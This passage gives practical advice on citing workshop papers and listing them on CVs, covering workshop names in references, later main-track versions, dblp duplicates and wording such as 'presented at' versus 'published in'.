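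Honest authors can also be unsure how to classify a workshop paper. On Academia Stack Exchange, a researcher asked whether a paper from a workshop that promised to include accepted papers in the main conference's proceedings would belong to the main conference's category, which had a good rating. It doesn't, at least for ICORE's ranking. An author should name the workshop even when its papers appear in the main conference's proceedings.

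References in other papers also need all the authors, the title, the workshop's name, the conference and the year, with a link if there is a public copy. For the manipulation study, the venue part would read "Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), NeurIPS 2024". "NeurIPS 2024 Workshop" is accurate but too vague to be much use, since a large conference has dozens of workshops. Reference software sometimes fills in only the conference, so the entry is worth checking by hand.

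If a main-track version appears later, other researchers should normally cite that one, and cite the workshop version only for material that the authors later removed or changed. On a CV, the two versions belong in one entry, for example an ICLR 2025 paper with the note "earlier version at the SoLaR workshop, NeurIPS 2024". Copying a publication list from dblp can make one project look like two papers, because dblp lists the preprint and the published version separately.

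For a workshop paper, "presented at" is less likely to mislead than "published in". Before December, the entry for a paper accepted at one of this year's NeurIPS workshops should say "accepted, to be presented December 2026". A short talk should be listed as a "spotlight talk at the workshop", so that nobody confuses it with a main-track spotlight. People with several papers can put workshop papers under a separate heading. A fellow with only one paper can keep a single list called "Papers", as long as the entry names the workshop.
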